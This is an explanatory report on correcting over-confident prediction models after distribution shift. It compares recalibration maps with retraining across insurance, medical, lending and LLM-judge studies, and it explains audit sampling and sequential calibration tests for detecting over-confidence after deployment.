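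Afrin and Shihab also tested maps on language models used as judges, which read another model's answer and state the probability that it is correct. The judges covered eight kinds of task, including mathematics, reading comprehension and computer code. For each judge, the researchers fitted a map on one kind of task and applied it to another, much as an insurer might fit a map on motor claims and use it on property claims. This gave 1,176 transfers. The table shows the 448 main ones, and a transfer counts as harmful if the map made the Brier score worse.

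| Map | Average change in Brier score | Harmful transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, from the other task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt, from the other task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic, from the other task | −0.078 | 33% |
| Platt with reweighting | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt with prior correction, no new labels | +0.023 | 49% |
| Temperature, from 16 labels on the new task | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt, from 16 labels on the new task | −0.136 | 12% |

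Sixteen labels from the new task produced a better Platt map than 24 from the old one. The advantage was smaller for temperature scaling, and the uncertainty intervals overlapped considerably. Small samples hurt Platt scaling in particular. In about a fifth of the fits on the old task, the slope was close to zero, so the map gave nearly every answer the same score.

These results don't mean that an insurer can recalibrate with 16 audited claims. The judges' original scores had an average Brier score of 0.414, much worse than the 0.25 from giving every answer a probability of 0.5, and the best map only brought them to about 0.243. Scores that bad are easy to improve, whereas a model with a Brier score of 0.179 has far less error to remove. Consistent with this, among four larger models with better original scores, a Platt map from another task did harm in 55% of transfers.

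To find out why reweighting and prior correction had failed, Afrin and Shihab built artificial shifts from the judges' records. When only the mix changed, in a way designed to defeat an ordinary Platt map, reweighting lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256. When only the base rate changed, prior correction lowered it from 0.233 to 0.173 if the true rates were known, and to 0.214 if the method estimated the new rate without labels. When the relation changed, every method had a Brier score of about 0.31.

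Both corrections therefore work when their assumptions hold, but the real tasks violated those assumptions. A simple text classifier could usually separate the two tasks' questions perfectly, so no old questions were similar enough to the new ones to be given more weight. The weights came out almost equal, and reweighting changed nothing. Motor and property claims might overlap just as little.

Better probabilities also did not always lead to better decisions. In a separate test, the researchers accepted an answer if its score was at least 0.5. A Platt map fitted on the other tasks lowered many scores below that threshold, which cut the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37% and raised the average cost of decisions from 0.507 to 0.728. An insurer should therefore test a new map with the threshold it will use, and count the decisions that change.

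### Calibrating for unknown shifts

Operators can also prepare a map for shifts they can't predict. In their study of image classifiers, Roschewitz and colleagues added unrelated photographs of textures, equal in number to about 10% of the calibration set, to the data used for fitting the maps. This improved calibration on shifted images across all eight tasks, even when the task was reading medical scans. Simple temperature scaling with these photographs did at least as well as a method designed for shifted data.

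The likely reason is that the model gives confident answers about the pictures to questions it can't answer, so fitting the map to them lowers the model's confidence everywhere. That would also explain why these maps sometimes had much higher calibration error on familiar images. An insurer might do the equivalent by adding some dental claims when calibrating a model for home insurance, but nobody seems to have tested this on claims.

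Adding the pictures did not help ensembles and often worsened their calibration on both familiar and shifted images. Roschewitz and colleagues got the best results on shifted images by applying ordinary temperature scaling to each model before averaging. Scaling the average instead gave better calibration on familiar images, so an insurer with an ensemble still has to choose whether to favour familiar or shifted claims.

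## Whether retraining does better than recalibration

Unlike the usual recalibration maps, retraining can change how claims rank, use facts the old model ignored, and learn that a familiar fact now leads to a different decision. But it has to estimate far more from the new data, and for that reason it did worse than recalibration in some direct comparisons.

### What retraining can change

After the court ruling in the earlier example, a perfect recalibration map gives all 400 claims in the insurer's top band a score of 0.55. With a cut-off of 0.5, the insurer still denies them all, and 180 of those denials are wrong. A retrained model could score the 100 claims affected by the ruling near 0 and the other 300 at about 0.73. The insurer would then pay the affected claims, and wrong denials would fall to 80.

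Retraining works only if the training data include the ground for denial and enough claims labelled under the new law. The insurer may be able to produce those labels quickly by relabelling every past claim that it denied only under the exclusion.

A smaller repair can use the same information. The insurer keeps the old score *s* and adds one input, a flag *f* that is 1 if the exclusion was the only ground for denial and 0 if it wasn't:

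ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) + *c* × *f*

That leaves three numbers to estimate, while a full model may have hundreds. *Learning from drops*, a review of cancer models based on blood and other fluid samples, calls this kind of addition model extension. It suggests re-estimating the existing weights when the relation between facts and outcomes differs substantially from that in the original data. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* gives similar advice. If a model still ranks people well but its probabilities are off, simple recalibration can often improve calibration about as much as a more complex revision. Improving the ranking may require more than recalibration.

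### Lung transplants from 2010 to 2015

Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, tested five updating strategies on data from US lung transplant patients. Their model uses eight facts, such as age, diagnosis and need for oxygen, to predict whether a patient will die within a year. They fitted it to 2,853 patients who had transplants between 2007 and 2009, of whom 508 died. Over the next 24 quarters, they updated it on each quarter's patients and tested it on the following quarter's. An average quarter had 456 patients and 60 deaths.

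| Strategy | Numbers estimated per update | Brier score | AUC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.791 |
| Recalibrate the intercept | 1 | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.758 |
| Recalibrate intercept and slope | 2 | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.771 |
| Let statistical tests choose the update | 7.2 on average | 0.116 | 0.575 | 0.118 |
| Refit the whole model | 15 | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.021 |

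Refitting every quarter gave the same Brier score as doing nothing, but made calibration much worse. The calibration slope was 0.021, which means the predicted log-odds were nearly 50 times too spread out. A few extreme predictions probably caused much of that, because the ranking worsened much less.

The likely cause is the small number of deaths in each quarter. The original fit had about 34 deaths for each number it estimated, while a quarterly refit had four. One of the model's inputs is a creatinine rise of 150% or more, which no patient had in seven of the 24 quarters, so those quarters held no information about its weight. When Schnellinger and colleagues refitted the model each quarter on the latest eight quarters, which had roughly 480 deaths, its Brier score improved to 0.113 and its slope to 0.761, which matched recalibration.

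The conditions also suited recalibration. The death rate had fallen from 17.8% to 13.2%, and intercept correction is designed for that kind of change. The model discriminated weakly, with an AUC of about 0.60, and refitting used the same eight variables, so it had little chance of ranking patients better. Predicting a 13.2% chance of death for every patient would have given a Brier score of about 0.115, better than the original model's and only slightly worse than the recalibrated model's. Schnellinger and colleagues warn that intercept correction might not perform best where patients' characteristics change more.

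### How many new outcomes retraining needs

Small samples favour recalibration because it estimates fewer weights. If an analyst fits *k* weights to *n* cases by logistic regression, a standard approximation is that errors in the estimated weights raise the expected log loss on new cases by about *k* / (2*n*). For one quarter of transplant patients, that is 0.016 for a full refit and 0.001 for an intercept correction. Retraining is worthwhile only if it removes enough additional error to make up the difference.

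In the court example, separating the affected claims from the others would lower the average log loss by about 0.05 across all 2,000 claims in the insurer's sample. Retraining a model with 200 weights on about 2,000 newly audited claims would cancel that gain. If the possible gain were 0.005, the insurer would need about 20,000 claims for the gain and the loss from retraining to cancel out. Adding the single flag would lose less than 0.001 of the gain with 2,000 claims. These figures are only rough, because the formula is too optimistic when there are few cases per weight and doesn't apply directly to decision trees, which have no fixed number of weights.

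In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) varied the number of new outcomes directly. They fitted a score to a 2015 survey of US school students, using 14 answers to identify students who reported a suicide attempt in the past year. They tested ways of updating it on four later surveys, using between 250 and 4,000 newly labelled students and repeating each test 50 times.

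With 250 labels, which typically included 19 to 27 reported attempts, intercept correction had a better Brier score and AUC than refitting in all 50 repetitions for every survey. Refitting lowered the AUC by about 0.04 compared with leaving the score unchanged. Even with 1,000 labels, intercept correction had the better Brier score at least 98% of the time. The refitted models still did worse when their weights were shrunk more strongly towards zero, a common defence against overfitting.

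The original score kept an AUC of at least 0.85 throughout, so weak discrimination can't explain this result. But its slope also stayed close to 1, so only its average had drifted, and an intercept correction again suited that. In 2021 even the average was about right, and updating mainly added random variation. Ma and colleagues also fitted models to the whole of the preceding survey, with more than 10,000 students each time. These didn't reliably improve on the 2015 score, so newer training data don't guarantee a better model.

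### Where retraining won

The closest comparison to claims comes from lending. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, used 1.35 million loans made between 2007 and 2018. They trained boosted trees on the loans made before 2010 to predict default, then compared three approaches over the next nine years: leaving the model alone, fitting a new isotonic map every year, and retraining every year on the previous three years of loans.

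| Average over nine years | Left alone | Recalibrated yearly | Retrained yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.608 | 0.608 | 0.661 |
| ECE | 0.035 | 0.026 | 0.025 |
| Brier score | 0.147 | 0.145 | 0.140 |

Retraining and recalibration improved calibration almost equally. But recalibration improved the Brier score only just over a quarter as much as retraining did, and most of the difference probably came from retraining's better ranking. A lender that monitored only the ECE would have seen no reason to retrain. Recalibrating every year also made performance less steady than leaving the model alone, which Rahman and Tabassum attribute to refitting such a flexible curve each year.

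This is a preprint with stray file tags still in its text, and its experiment has three weaknesses. The original model learned only from the first two and a half years of loans, so retraining may have helped partly because it added more data, not just newer data. The experiment also treats each year's defaults as known when the year ends, although borrowers can default later. Finally, the data include only loans that the lender granted, so outcomes for rejected applicants are missing.

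Retraining also has an advantage when something new affects the outcome. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* (Tanner, Keogh and colleagues, 2023) simulated the arrival of a new treatment and compared recalibration, refitting and Bayesian updating, which adjusts the old weights using new data. Only refitting and Bayesian updating could add the treatment as an input. In one version of the simulation, with 1,000 new patients a month, these two methods kept the calibration intercept within 0.02 of 0 after the treatment had been introduced. The intercept was between −0.25 and −0.33 with quarterly recalibration, and between −0.58 and −1.18 with no updating.

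Tanner and colleagues also updated a model of COVID-19 deaths on real data, the records of a million people in the UK, and no method was best in every period. After recalibration on data from August to October 2020, the model had an intercept of 3.16 the following winter, which implies more than 20 times as many deaths as it predicted. The refitted model, which used regional infection rates as a new input, had an intercept of −0.04. But in the next period, from February to April 2021, the refitted model's intercept was −1.10, worse than the −0.49 of the original model without any updates. A home insurer that recalibrated its model just before or just after a hurricane could make similar mistakes.

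Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift*, combined old and new knowledge in another way, using data on 141,696 hospital patients to predict kidney injury. They trained one set of boosted trees by updating the old model with a new year's patients, and a second set from scratch on the same patients. They then used logistic regression to weight the two sets. The combination ranked patients better than either the old model or the newly fitted one, regardless of the amount of new data. With only a quarter of the new training data, the newly fitted model often ranked patients worse than the old one.

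Zhang and colleagues report only the AUC, which doesn't measure calibration. They also didn't test recalibration, but this matters less for ranking, which recalibration generally leaves unchanged.

### A retraining study without a recalibration test

*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) makes a strong case for frequent retraining. The researchers used data from 409,307 visits to a children's hospital in Perth, Australia, to predict which patients the hospital would admit. Like claim files, the data combine codes and dates with free-text notes. The researchers simulated five years of use for models retrained at nine different intervals, from a week to three years, and for a model that was never retrained.

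| Average over five years | Weekly retraining | Retraining every three years | Never retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.843 | 0.843 | 0.822 |
| Average daily error in predicted admissions | 2.6 | 5.9 | 7.7 |

Compared with no retraining, weekly retraining also lowered the Brier score from 0.123 to 0.113 and the ECE from 0.052 to 0.031. Monthly retraining did about as well. Sample size was much less of a problem than in the transplant study, because an average week brought about 1,300 visits and 260 admissions.

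But Williams and colleagues didn't test recalibration alone, so the study can't show that retraining was necessary to restore calibration. The model they never retrained had an average calibration intercept of 0.321, which corresponds to odds of admission about 1.4 times too low. An intercept correction could have fixed at least part of that. The three-year results also suggest that recalibration could have helped, because rare retraining matched the weekly model's average AUC but not its calibration. Retraining every few years and recalibrating every month might have worked nearly as well, but the study didn't test that.

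The study does show a gain in ranking that recalibration couldn't have provided. By 2024, the AUC of the model that was never retrained had fallen to 0.799, while that of the model retrained weekly was 0.838.

### The comparisons side by side

| Study | Data and design | Strategies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schnellinger and colleagues | 10,948 transplant patients over 24 quarters | No update, recalibration, choice by tests, refitting | Recalibration won with little data; refitting drew level with more |
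| Ma and colleagues | Four later school surveys, 250 to 4,000 new labels | No update, recalibration, refitting | Intercept correction beat refitting when labels were scarce |
| Rahman and Tabassum | 1.35 million loans, nine yearly tests | No update, recalibration, retraining, a mix started by alarms | Similar calibration; retraining ranked loans better |
| Tanner and colleagues | Simulated patients and a million UK records | No update, recalibration, refitting, Bayesian updating | Refitting and Bayesian updating used a new treatment well; no consistent winner on real data |
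| Zhang and colleagues | 141,696 hospital patients, six yearly tests | Old model, refitting, transfer learning | Transfer learning had the best AUC; no calibration results |
| Williams and colleagues | 409,307 emergency visits over a five-year simulation | No update, nine retraining intervals | Frequent retraining beat no update; no recalibration test |

Other models have needed different remedies. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* found that every updating method improved the calibration of a COVID-19 model and left it with a similar AUC, so its researchers chose recalibration, which needs fewer patients. *Emerging algorithmic bias* followed three models of surgical outcomes for ten years. Recalibration restored both calibration and accuracy in the model that predicted readmission, but in the models that predicted death and pneumonia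 it stabilized calibration without restoring accuracy.

Retraining and recalibration can also work together. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes a study in which Davis and colleagues retrained a kidney-injury model once and recalibrated it twice over six years, when monitoring showed a need. The updated model was better calibrated than the original or one retrained every year.

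None of these studies tested decisions to pay or deny claims. *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing* (2026) covers insurance pricing rather than claims, and it considers only periodic retraining. One reason it gives is that frequent model changes may be difficult in such a heavily regulated industry.

### Losing what the model knew about rare claims

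A model retrained only on recent claims can lose what it had learned about rare ones. If one claim in 1,000 is of a certain kind, a sample of 2,000 claims has about a 14% chance of containing none, and it will usually contain too few to learn from. If a home insurer retrained its model on three years of claims without a hurricane, the model might perform very well until the next hurricane and then handle those claims badly.

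Tanner and colleagues had this problem when their simulated treatment also went to a small group with another illness. With new patients each month, they could refit the model in only 5% to 32% of the simulated datasets, depending on the quarter. When they couldn't, they kept the previous model, and average calibration was worse than with simple recalibration. Bayesian updating kept the intercept within 0.04 of 0 because it didn't have to learn every weight from the new data alone.

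Keeping old claims in the training data also protects this knowledge, but it slows the model's response to change. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* that if an outcome becomes steadily more common over five years, a model fitted to all five years will be calibrated to the middle of the period. If the share of non-payable claims rose from 10% to 20%, the new model's scores would average about 15%. The insurer could retrain on all five years and then recalibrate on the most recent claims. It would also have to relabel or remove old claims decided under rules that no longer apply.

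### Learning from the model's own denials

Retraining needs so many labels that an operator may be tempted to use the claim results it already has on file. If the model helped decide those claims, its mistakes become part of the next model's training data. Jenkins and colleagues cite a warning by Lenert and colleagues that models in use can affect the data and therefore their own later performance.

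A thought experiment shows how severe this can be. The insurer uses its over-confident model with a cut-off of 0.5 and follows every recommendation. The only successful appeals come from a quarter of the people it wrongly denies. The insurer never reopens paid claims. At the end of the year, it labels each claim with the final result and retrains the model on those labels. The table leaves out the band at the cut-off.

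| Original score | Claims | Truly not payable | Decision | Recorded as not payable | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 800 | 0.14 | Pay | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 400 | 0.33 | Pay | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 200 | 0.61 | Deny | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 400 | 0.80 | Deny | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Of the 80 people wrongly denied in the top band, 20 win an appeal, and the insurer records the other 60 denials as correct. The records therefore show 380 of the 400 claims as non-payable. This matches the model's predicted 95%, so its over-confidence in this band does not appear in them.

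The next year, similar claims arrive and the retrained model makes the same recommendations. When the insurer compares the new scores with the new records, every point on the calibration curve lies on the diagonal and the ECE is 0, because nobody reviewed the errors. A random audit would show that retraining had raised the true ECE for these four bands from 0.07 to 0.20.

The size of the distortion depends on the share of wrong denials that are overturned on appeal. If that share is *w*, and *p* is the true share of denied claims that are not payable, the recorded share is 1 − *w*(1 − *p*). When *w* is 0.25, the recorded share is at least 0.75, so even if the original model wrongly denied every claim in a group, the retrained model would learn to deny them with 75% confidence.

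Recalibrating on these records would produce the same false scores, but the insurer could discard the map and still have the original scores. Retraining can do more lasting damage. The new model gives a score of 0 to both groups of paid claims, although 14% of one group and 33% of the other are not payable. Even a perfect map, later fitted to audited claims, could only give both groups the same score of 0.20.

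In practice, examiners would catch some wrong denials and fraud investigators would reopen some paid claims, so the records would be less misleading. The insurer still couldn't tell from the records how many errors remained. With 2,000 randomly audited claims, it can fit a recalibration map with two parameters without using the contaminated records. Retraining a large model would probably require many more claims, and the insurer would have to hold back some of the audited claims to test the retrained model.

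## How over-confidence is detected after deployment

Wrong denials can go unnoticed in an insurer's records, so the insurer has to audit random claims for as long as it uses the model. It also needs a rule for telling a real fault from an unlucky sample.

### When over-confidence is systematic

Over-confidence is systematic when the gap between confidence and accuracy is too large to be chance and recurs in the same direction in later periods. Suppose an insurer audits 150 random denials every quarter, all with a confidence score of 0.95. If the scores are right, reviewers will find seven or eight wrong denials in an average quarter, and 13 or more in only about 4% of quarters. Counts of 16, 14, 17 and 15 over a year would therefore show systematic over-confidence. Counts of 14, 5, 3 and 9 would not, because although the first count is high, the year's total of 31 is almost the same as the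 30 expected if the scores are right.

Testing a full year's forecasts together can also miss miscalibration. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, describe a weather forecaster who waits until the end of the year to test her forecasts. If their bias changes direction halfway through the year, the errors can cancel out and make the forecasts seem calibrated.

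Even a systematic gap may not matter much. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) studied models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals. The AUCs did not change significantly from year to year. The calibration curves for delirium and sepsis shifted, but the models remained about as useful for decisions at the relevant thresholds, so an operator might have gained little by updating them at once.

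### How many denials to audit

The required sample depends mainly on the size of the fall in accuracy that the operator wants to detect. If the scores imply an accuracy of *a* and the true accuracy has fallen to *b*, the approximate number of audited denials is

*n* = ((1.645 × √(*a*(1 − *a*)) + 0.842 × √(*b*(1 − *b*))) / (*a* − *b*))²

The value 1.645 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% in a one-sided test, which looks only for a fall. The value 0.842 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real fall to *b*, at 80%.

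| Accuracy of denials falls from 95% to | Audited denials needed |
|---|---|
| 94% | 3,100 |
| 93% | 820 |
| 90% | 150 |
| 80% | 27 |

The formula gives slightly optimistic results when there are few mistakes. It gives 22 for the last row, so the table uses an exact calculation there instead.

A fault that affects only one kind of claim is much harder to detect from overall accuracy. Suppose a tenth of denials are storm claims, and accuracy falls from 95% to 80% for those claims alone. Overall accuracy then falls by only 1.5 points. Detecting the fault would take about 1,400 audited denials if the audit covered all kinds of claims, but only 27 if it covered storm claims alone.

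US unemployment insurance already has a permanent audit of denials. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *UI Benefit Accuracy Measurement Fact Sheet*, states draw random samples of claims every week. Each year, every state reviews 150 denials in each of three categories (the applicant's past earnings, the reason for leaving the last job, and other grounds), plus at least 360 payments. The department's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) gave states instructions for completing the 2025 samples, so the audit is still running.

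A year's sample in one category is just large enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90%. Detecting a fall to 93% would take more than five years. The program checks agencies' decisions, not model scores, but an agency that used a model could record the model's scores for the same claims.

### Why weekly checks raise false alarms

The 5% false alarm rate applies to a single test on a sample whose size the operator fixed beforehand. An insurer that runs the test on a new sample every week has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. Over a year, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%, if the model stays perfectly calibrated. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) likewise warns that a test repeated daily will eventually raise a false alarm if the operator never stops.

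The insurer could use a stricter weekly limit, with a false alarm rate of about 0.1% per test, to keep the chance of any false alarm in a year near 5%. But each weekly sample would then need about 345 denials instead of 150 to detect the same fall to 90%. The insurer would also have to tighten the limit again to keep the chance of a false alarm near 5% over two years.

### Tests that allow continuous checking

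A sequential test keeps a running measure of the evidence, which the operator can check after every claim. Arnold and colleagues build theirs from e-values. An e-value is a number that can't be negative and that averages at most 1 if the model is calibrated, so a large value is evidence against calibration. To test whether the accuracy of denials has fallen from *a* to *b*, the insurer multiplies one e-value for each audited denial:

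*M* = (*b* / *a*)ᴿ × ((1 − *b*) / (1 − *a*))ᵂ

Here *R* is the number of denials that reviewers found right and *W* is the number they found wrong. With *a* at 0.95 and *b* at 0.90, each right denial multiplies *M* by 0.947 and each wrong one doubles it. If accuracy is still 95%, the average multiplier is 0.95 × 0.947 + 0.05 × 2, which is 1, so *M* does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of *M* ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The insurer can therefore raise an alarm when *M* reaches 20, no matter how often or how long it checks. To limit the chance of a false alarm to α instead, it sets the alarm level at 1/α.

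If 15 of the first 150 audited denials are wrong, *M* is about 22 and the insurer raises an alarm. If 13 are wrong, *M* is only about 5, although 13 would have been enough for an alarm in a single test planned for exactly 150 denials. The sequential test requires more evidence because the insurer could have raised an alarm earlier, for example after five wrong denials in a row at the start. If accuracy is 90% from the beginning, the alarm comes after about 160 audited denials on average.

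*What Changed?* (2026) reports that, in tests on artificial data, a sequential test of this type raised no false alarms but took 20% longer to detect changes. A steady rise in *M* can also be useful before *M* reaches the alarm level. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) uses such rises to see when miscalibration begins.

This simple version is slow to detect a fault that begins late. Correct denials shrink *M*, so after 1,000 denials at 95% accuracy, *M* would typically be below one ten-millionth. If accuracy then fell to 90%, the insurer would need about 950 more audited denials to raise an alarm.

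Farran's monitor reduces this problem by calculating a separate product from every possible starting point and adding the products with weights that total 1. The chance of a false alarm over the model's whole life stays below the chosen limit, but products that start later need stronger evidence to trigger an alarm. In simulations, the monitor detected changes about as often as the best standard detector, though much more slowly when the change affected only some kinds of input. It detects only changes in calibration, so the insurer also needs an initial audit to find any over-confidence present from the first day.

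*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) adapts the cumulative sum chart, a tool from factory quality control. The chart adds the logarithms of similar ratios and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative, so a long run of good results can't offset later evidence of a fault. The operator chooses which fault to look for, such as model B's calibration slope of 0.5. The chart needs only scores and outcomes, so it also works for a vendor's model.

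Franck and colleagues simulated a model with that slope and added one new case at each step. The chart raised an alarm after 28 steps on average. They had set it to give a false alarm about once every 200 steps when the model was calibrated, or about once every four years with weekly steps. False alarms therefore continue at a chosen rate, whereas Farran's limit covers the model's whole life. A slope of 0.5 is a severe fault, and a milder one would take longer to detect.

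### Delayed appeals and settlements

All these tests need outcomes. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) calls the wait for outcomes a blind period and says it lasts days or weeks for card fraud and months to years for insurance claims.

Incomplete outcomes can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose appeals eventually overturn 96 of every 1,000 denials, but only 40 of those reversals come within three months. If an insurer compares the latest quarter's 40 with the previous year's 96, wrong denials will seem to have fallen by more than half, although nothing has changed. It should compare both groups at the same age, such as three months after the denial. Even then, a backlog that delays reversals would look like an improvement. Early settlements may also be unrepresentative, because the simplest disputes probably settle first.

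A random audit can find wrong denials without waiting for appeals, but the reviews take time. In a 2009 report format, the U.S. Department of Labor set a standard of reviewing 85% of sampled unemployment denials within 90 days. Suppose an insurer audits 50 confident denials a week, and each review takes 13 weeks. If accuracy falls from 95% to 90%, three or four weeks of samples will usually be enough to trigger an alarm, but the review time delays it until about 16 weeks after the fall. If the insurer issues 1,000 such denials a week, it will have made about 800 extra wrong denials by then.

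Delayed outcomes can also require a stricter test, because errors in cases awaiting outcomes at the same time may be related. When outcomes arrive *k* periods late, *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) raises the alarm level from 1/α to 2.718 × ln(*k*) / α. With a 13-week delay and a 5% false alarm rate (α = 0.05), *M* would have to reach about 139 instead of 20.

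*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested how delayed outcomes affect a simple detector, which raised an alarm when a model's precision (the share of its positive predictions that were right) fell by more than 5%. When outcomes were available immediately, the alarm came soon after precision began to fall. A one-week delay postponed the alarm by several steps, and with a one-month delay it never came. However, the simulation covered only about 33 days, so a longer one might well have produced an alarm.

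### What inputs and scores can reveal

While an insurer waits for outcomes, it can monitor the claims that arrive and the scores they receive. According to Solozobov, the most common measure in financial services is the population stability index, which compares the shares of cases in each score band:

Index = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose the share of claims in the insurer's top band rises from 20% to 40%, while the share in its lowest band falls from 40% to 20%. The index is 0.28, above the usual alarm level of 0.2. The insurer then knows that the mix of claims has changed, but not whether the scores are wrong, because a new mix can leave the calibration curve unchanged, as in the hurricane example.

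Such measures can still give an early warning. *Emerging algorithmic bias* cites a sepsis model whose alerts rose 43% in the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, after which a hospital temporarily switched it off. Monitoring inputs can also reveal changes in how staff record information. Jenkins and colleagues cite research in which new ways of measuring a model's inputs caused miscalibration in nine real examples.

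After a court ruling like the one described earlier, the index would stay at zero, because neither the files nor the scores change. Solozobov tested this limit by adding artificial changes to a set of about 590,000 card transactions. A combination of measures detected every change in the mix of transactions, but missed changes in how the recorded facts related to fraud when the facts themselves looked the same. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and no monitor that worked without outcomes gave a reliable signal.

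Some software estimates accuracy from the model's own confidence. This works only while the model is calibrated, so it can't detect over-confidence. For the insurer's top confidence band, it would estimate 95% accuracy, although reviewers found 80%.

### A moving window of COVID-19 patients

*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes a complete monitoring system and tests it on hospital records. The researchers fitted a model to predict whether a patient would survive for 28 days, using data from 7,346 COVID-19 patients admitted to New York hospitals in the first weeks of the pandemic. They then simulated the model's use on 25,677 later patients, up to April 2022.

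After every 500 new patients, the system calculated the integrated calibration index (ICI) for the latest 2,000. The ICI is the average distance between a smoothed calibration curve and the diagonal. If it was above 0.03, the system fitted an update to those 2,000 patients but waited 28 days to use it, when their survival outcomes were available. A version of the simulation that used outcomes immediately gave overly optimistic results. The researchers say that the lung transplant study by Schnellinger and colleagues has this fault.

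Without updates, the model's ICI rose from 0.047 on patients from the original period to 0.119 on the later patients. Its AUC hardly changed, falling from 0.772 to 0.758. When the system recalibrated the intercept and slope after each alarm, the ICI on the later patients was 0.016.

The alarm used a fixed error threshold rather than a statistical test, but chance alone would seldom trigger it. About 11% of the later patients died, so chance would typically shift the death rate in a sample of 2,000 by about 0.7 percentage points, well below the three points needed for an alarm. The researchers chose the window size and the threshold by rerunning the simulation on data up to November 2021, which overlap with their test data, so the results may be somewhat better than they would be on new data.

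Like the ECE, the ICI ignores the direction of errors, so an alarm didn't show whether the model was over-confident. It probably wasn't in this case, since survival rose from 77% in the original period to 89% among the later patients, which suggests that the old model, like EuroSCORE, predicted too many deaths. An insurer using this system would need to check the direction separately. It would also have to pay to establish outcomes, whereas the hospitals recorded theirs anyway. At the invented prices used earlier, auditing 500 new claims for each step would cost $72,500.

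### Calibration curves that move with each operation

*Emerging algorithmic bias* tested a system without a fixed window on 1,739,666 operations in US veterans' hospitals. The researchers fitted three random forests on 2013 operations to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. They then monitored the models from 2014 to 2023 with a method from *Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2020).

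The system adjusts a calibration curve slightly as each new outcome arrives. The distance between each prediction and the current curve estimates that prediction's calibration error. A drift detector called Adwin (short for adaptive windowing) compares older errors with newer ones and raises an alarm only if the errors have increased. After an alarm, Adwin returns a set of recent cases that reflect the model's current performance. A statistical procedure then uses these cases to choose between keeping the model as it is and recalibrating it with an intercept correction, a linear correction or a more flexible curve.

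Farran notes that Adwin limits false alarms within one window but not over an endless series of windows. The surgical study has no independent record of when calibration changed, so it can't show how many of its alarms were false. All three models needed recalibration in 2014, the first year after the training data, and the readmission and pneumonia models each needed it twice in 2020.

The system could choose only recalibration, so the study does not show whether retraining would have done better. The COVID-19 study did include refitting among its options. In the surgical study, recalibration left the readmission model less sensitive than it had been at the start, so the model identified a smaller share of the patients who were later readmitted.

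Without updates, the gap in accuracy between women and men grew in all three models. Recalibration affected each model differently.

| Model | Recalibrations in ten years | Effect on the accuracy gap between women and men |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 6 | Returned it almost to its original size |
| Death | 2 | Slowed its growth |
| Pneumonia | 4 | No clear effect |

Recalibration could also widen a calibration gap between groups. The original pneumonia model's calibration worsened for men and stayed about the same for women, which narrowed the gap between them. Recalibration helped men more than women, so the gap in later years was larger than it would have been without recalibration. This is probably because men had 91% of the operations and so dominated the overall curve that triggered and guided the updates. In the same model, the accuracy gap between Black and White patients also grew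 over time, and recalibration improved accuracy for both groups without closing that gap.

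## When over-confidence should trigger retraining

An audit alarm is evidence that a model's confidence is too high, but it doesn't determine how the insurer should respond. A trigger is a condition, set in advance, that requires the insurer to act when met. Retraining is the slowest and most expensive response, so its trigger should require the most evidence.

### The argument for retraining

The case for retraining has five premises:

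1. The over-confidence is real.
2. It changes decisions.
3. Recalibration can't remove it.
4. The insurer has enough sound new outcomes to train on.
5. On recent audited claims, the retrained model beats a recalibrated one by enough to justify its cost and risk.

All five have to hold. Each faces a serious objection, and the right alternative to retraining depends on which premise fails.

Reviewers' mistakes can make a model look over-confident. Reviewing a larger sample doesn't help, because reviewers would keep making the same mistakes. In the insurer's top band, reviewers found 80% of claims not payable, against a score of 0.95. If they misjudged one in ten payable claims and one in ten non-payable claims, the true share would be 87.5% (0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.80). Half of the 15-point gap would then come from the reviewers, and the other half would be real over-confidence. If a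 second, independent review closes the gap, the insurer should fix the review process instead of retraining the model.

Real over-confidence may not change any decision if the scores are far from the denial threshold. To check, the insurer can apply its threshold to corrected scores and count the recommendations that change. This count misses some harm, because an inflated score can also lead an examiner to sign a denial or a litigant to refuse a good offer. If no recommendation changes and nobody sees the scores, the insurer can wait until the next planned update to fix the over-confidence.

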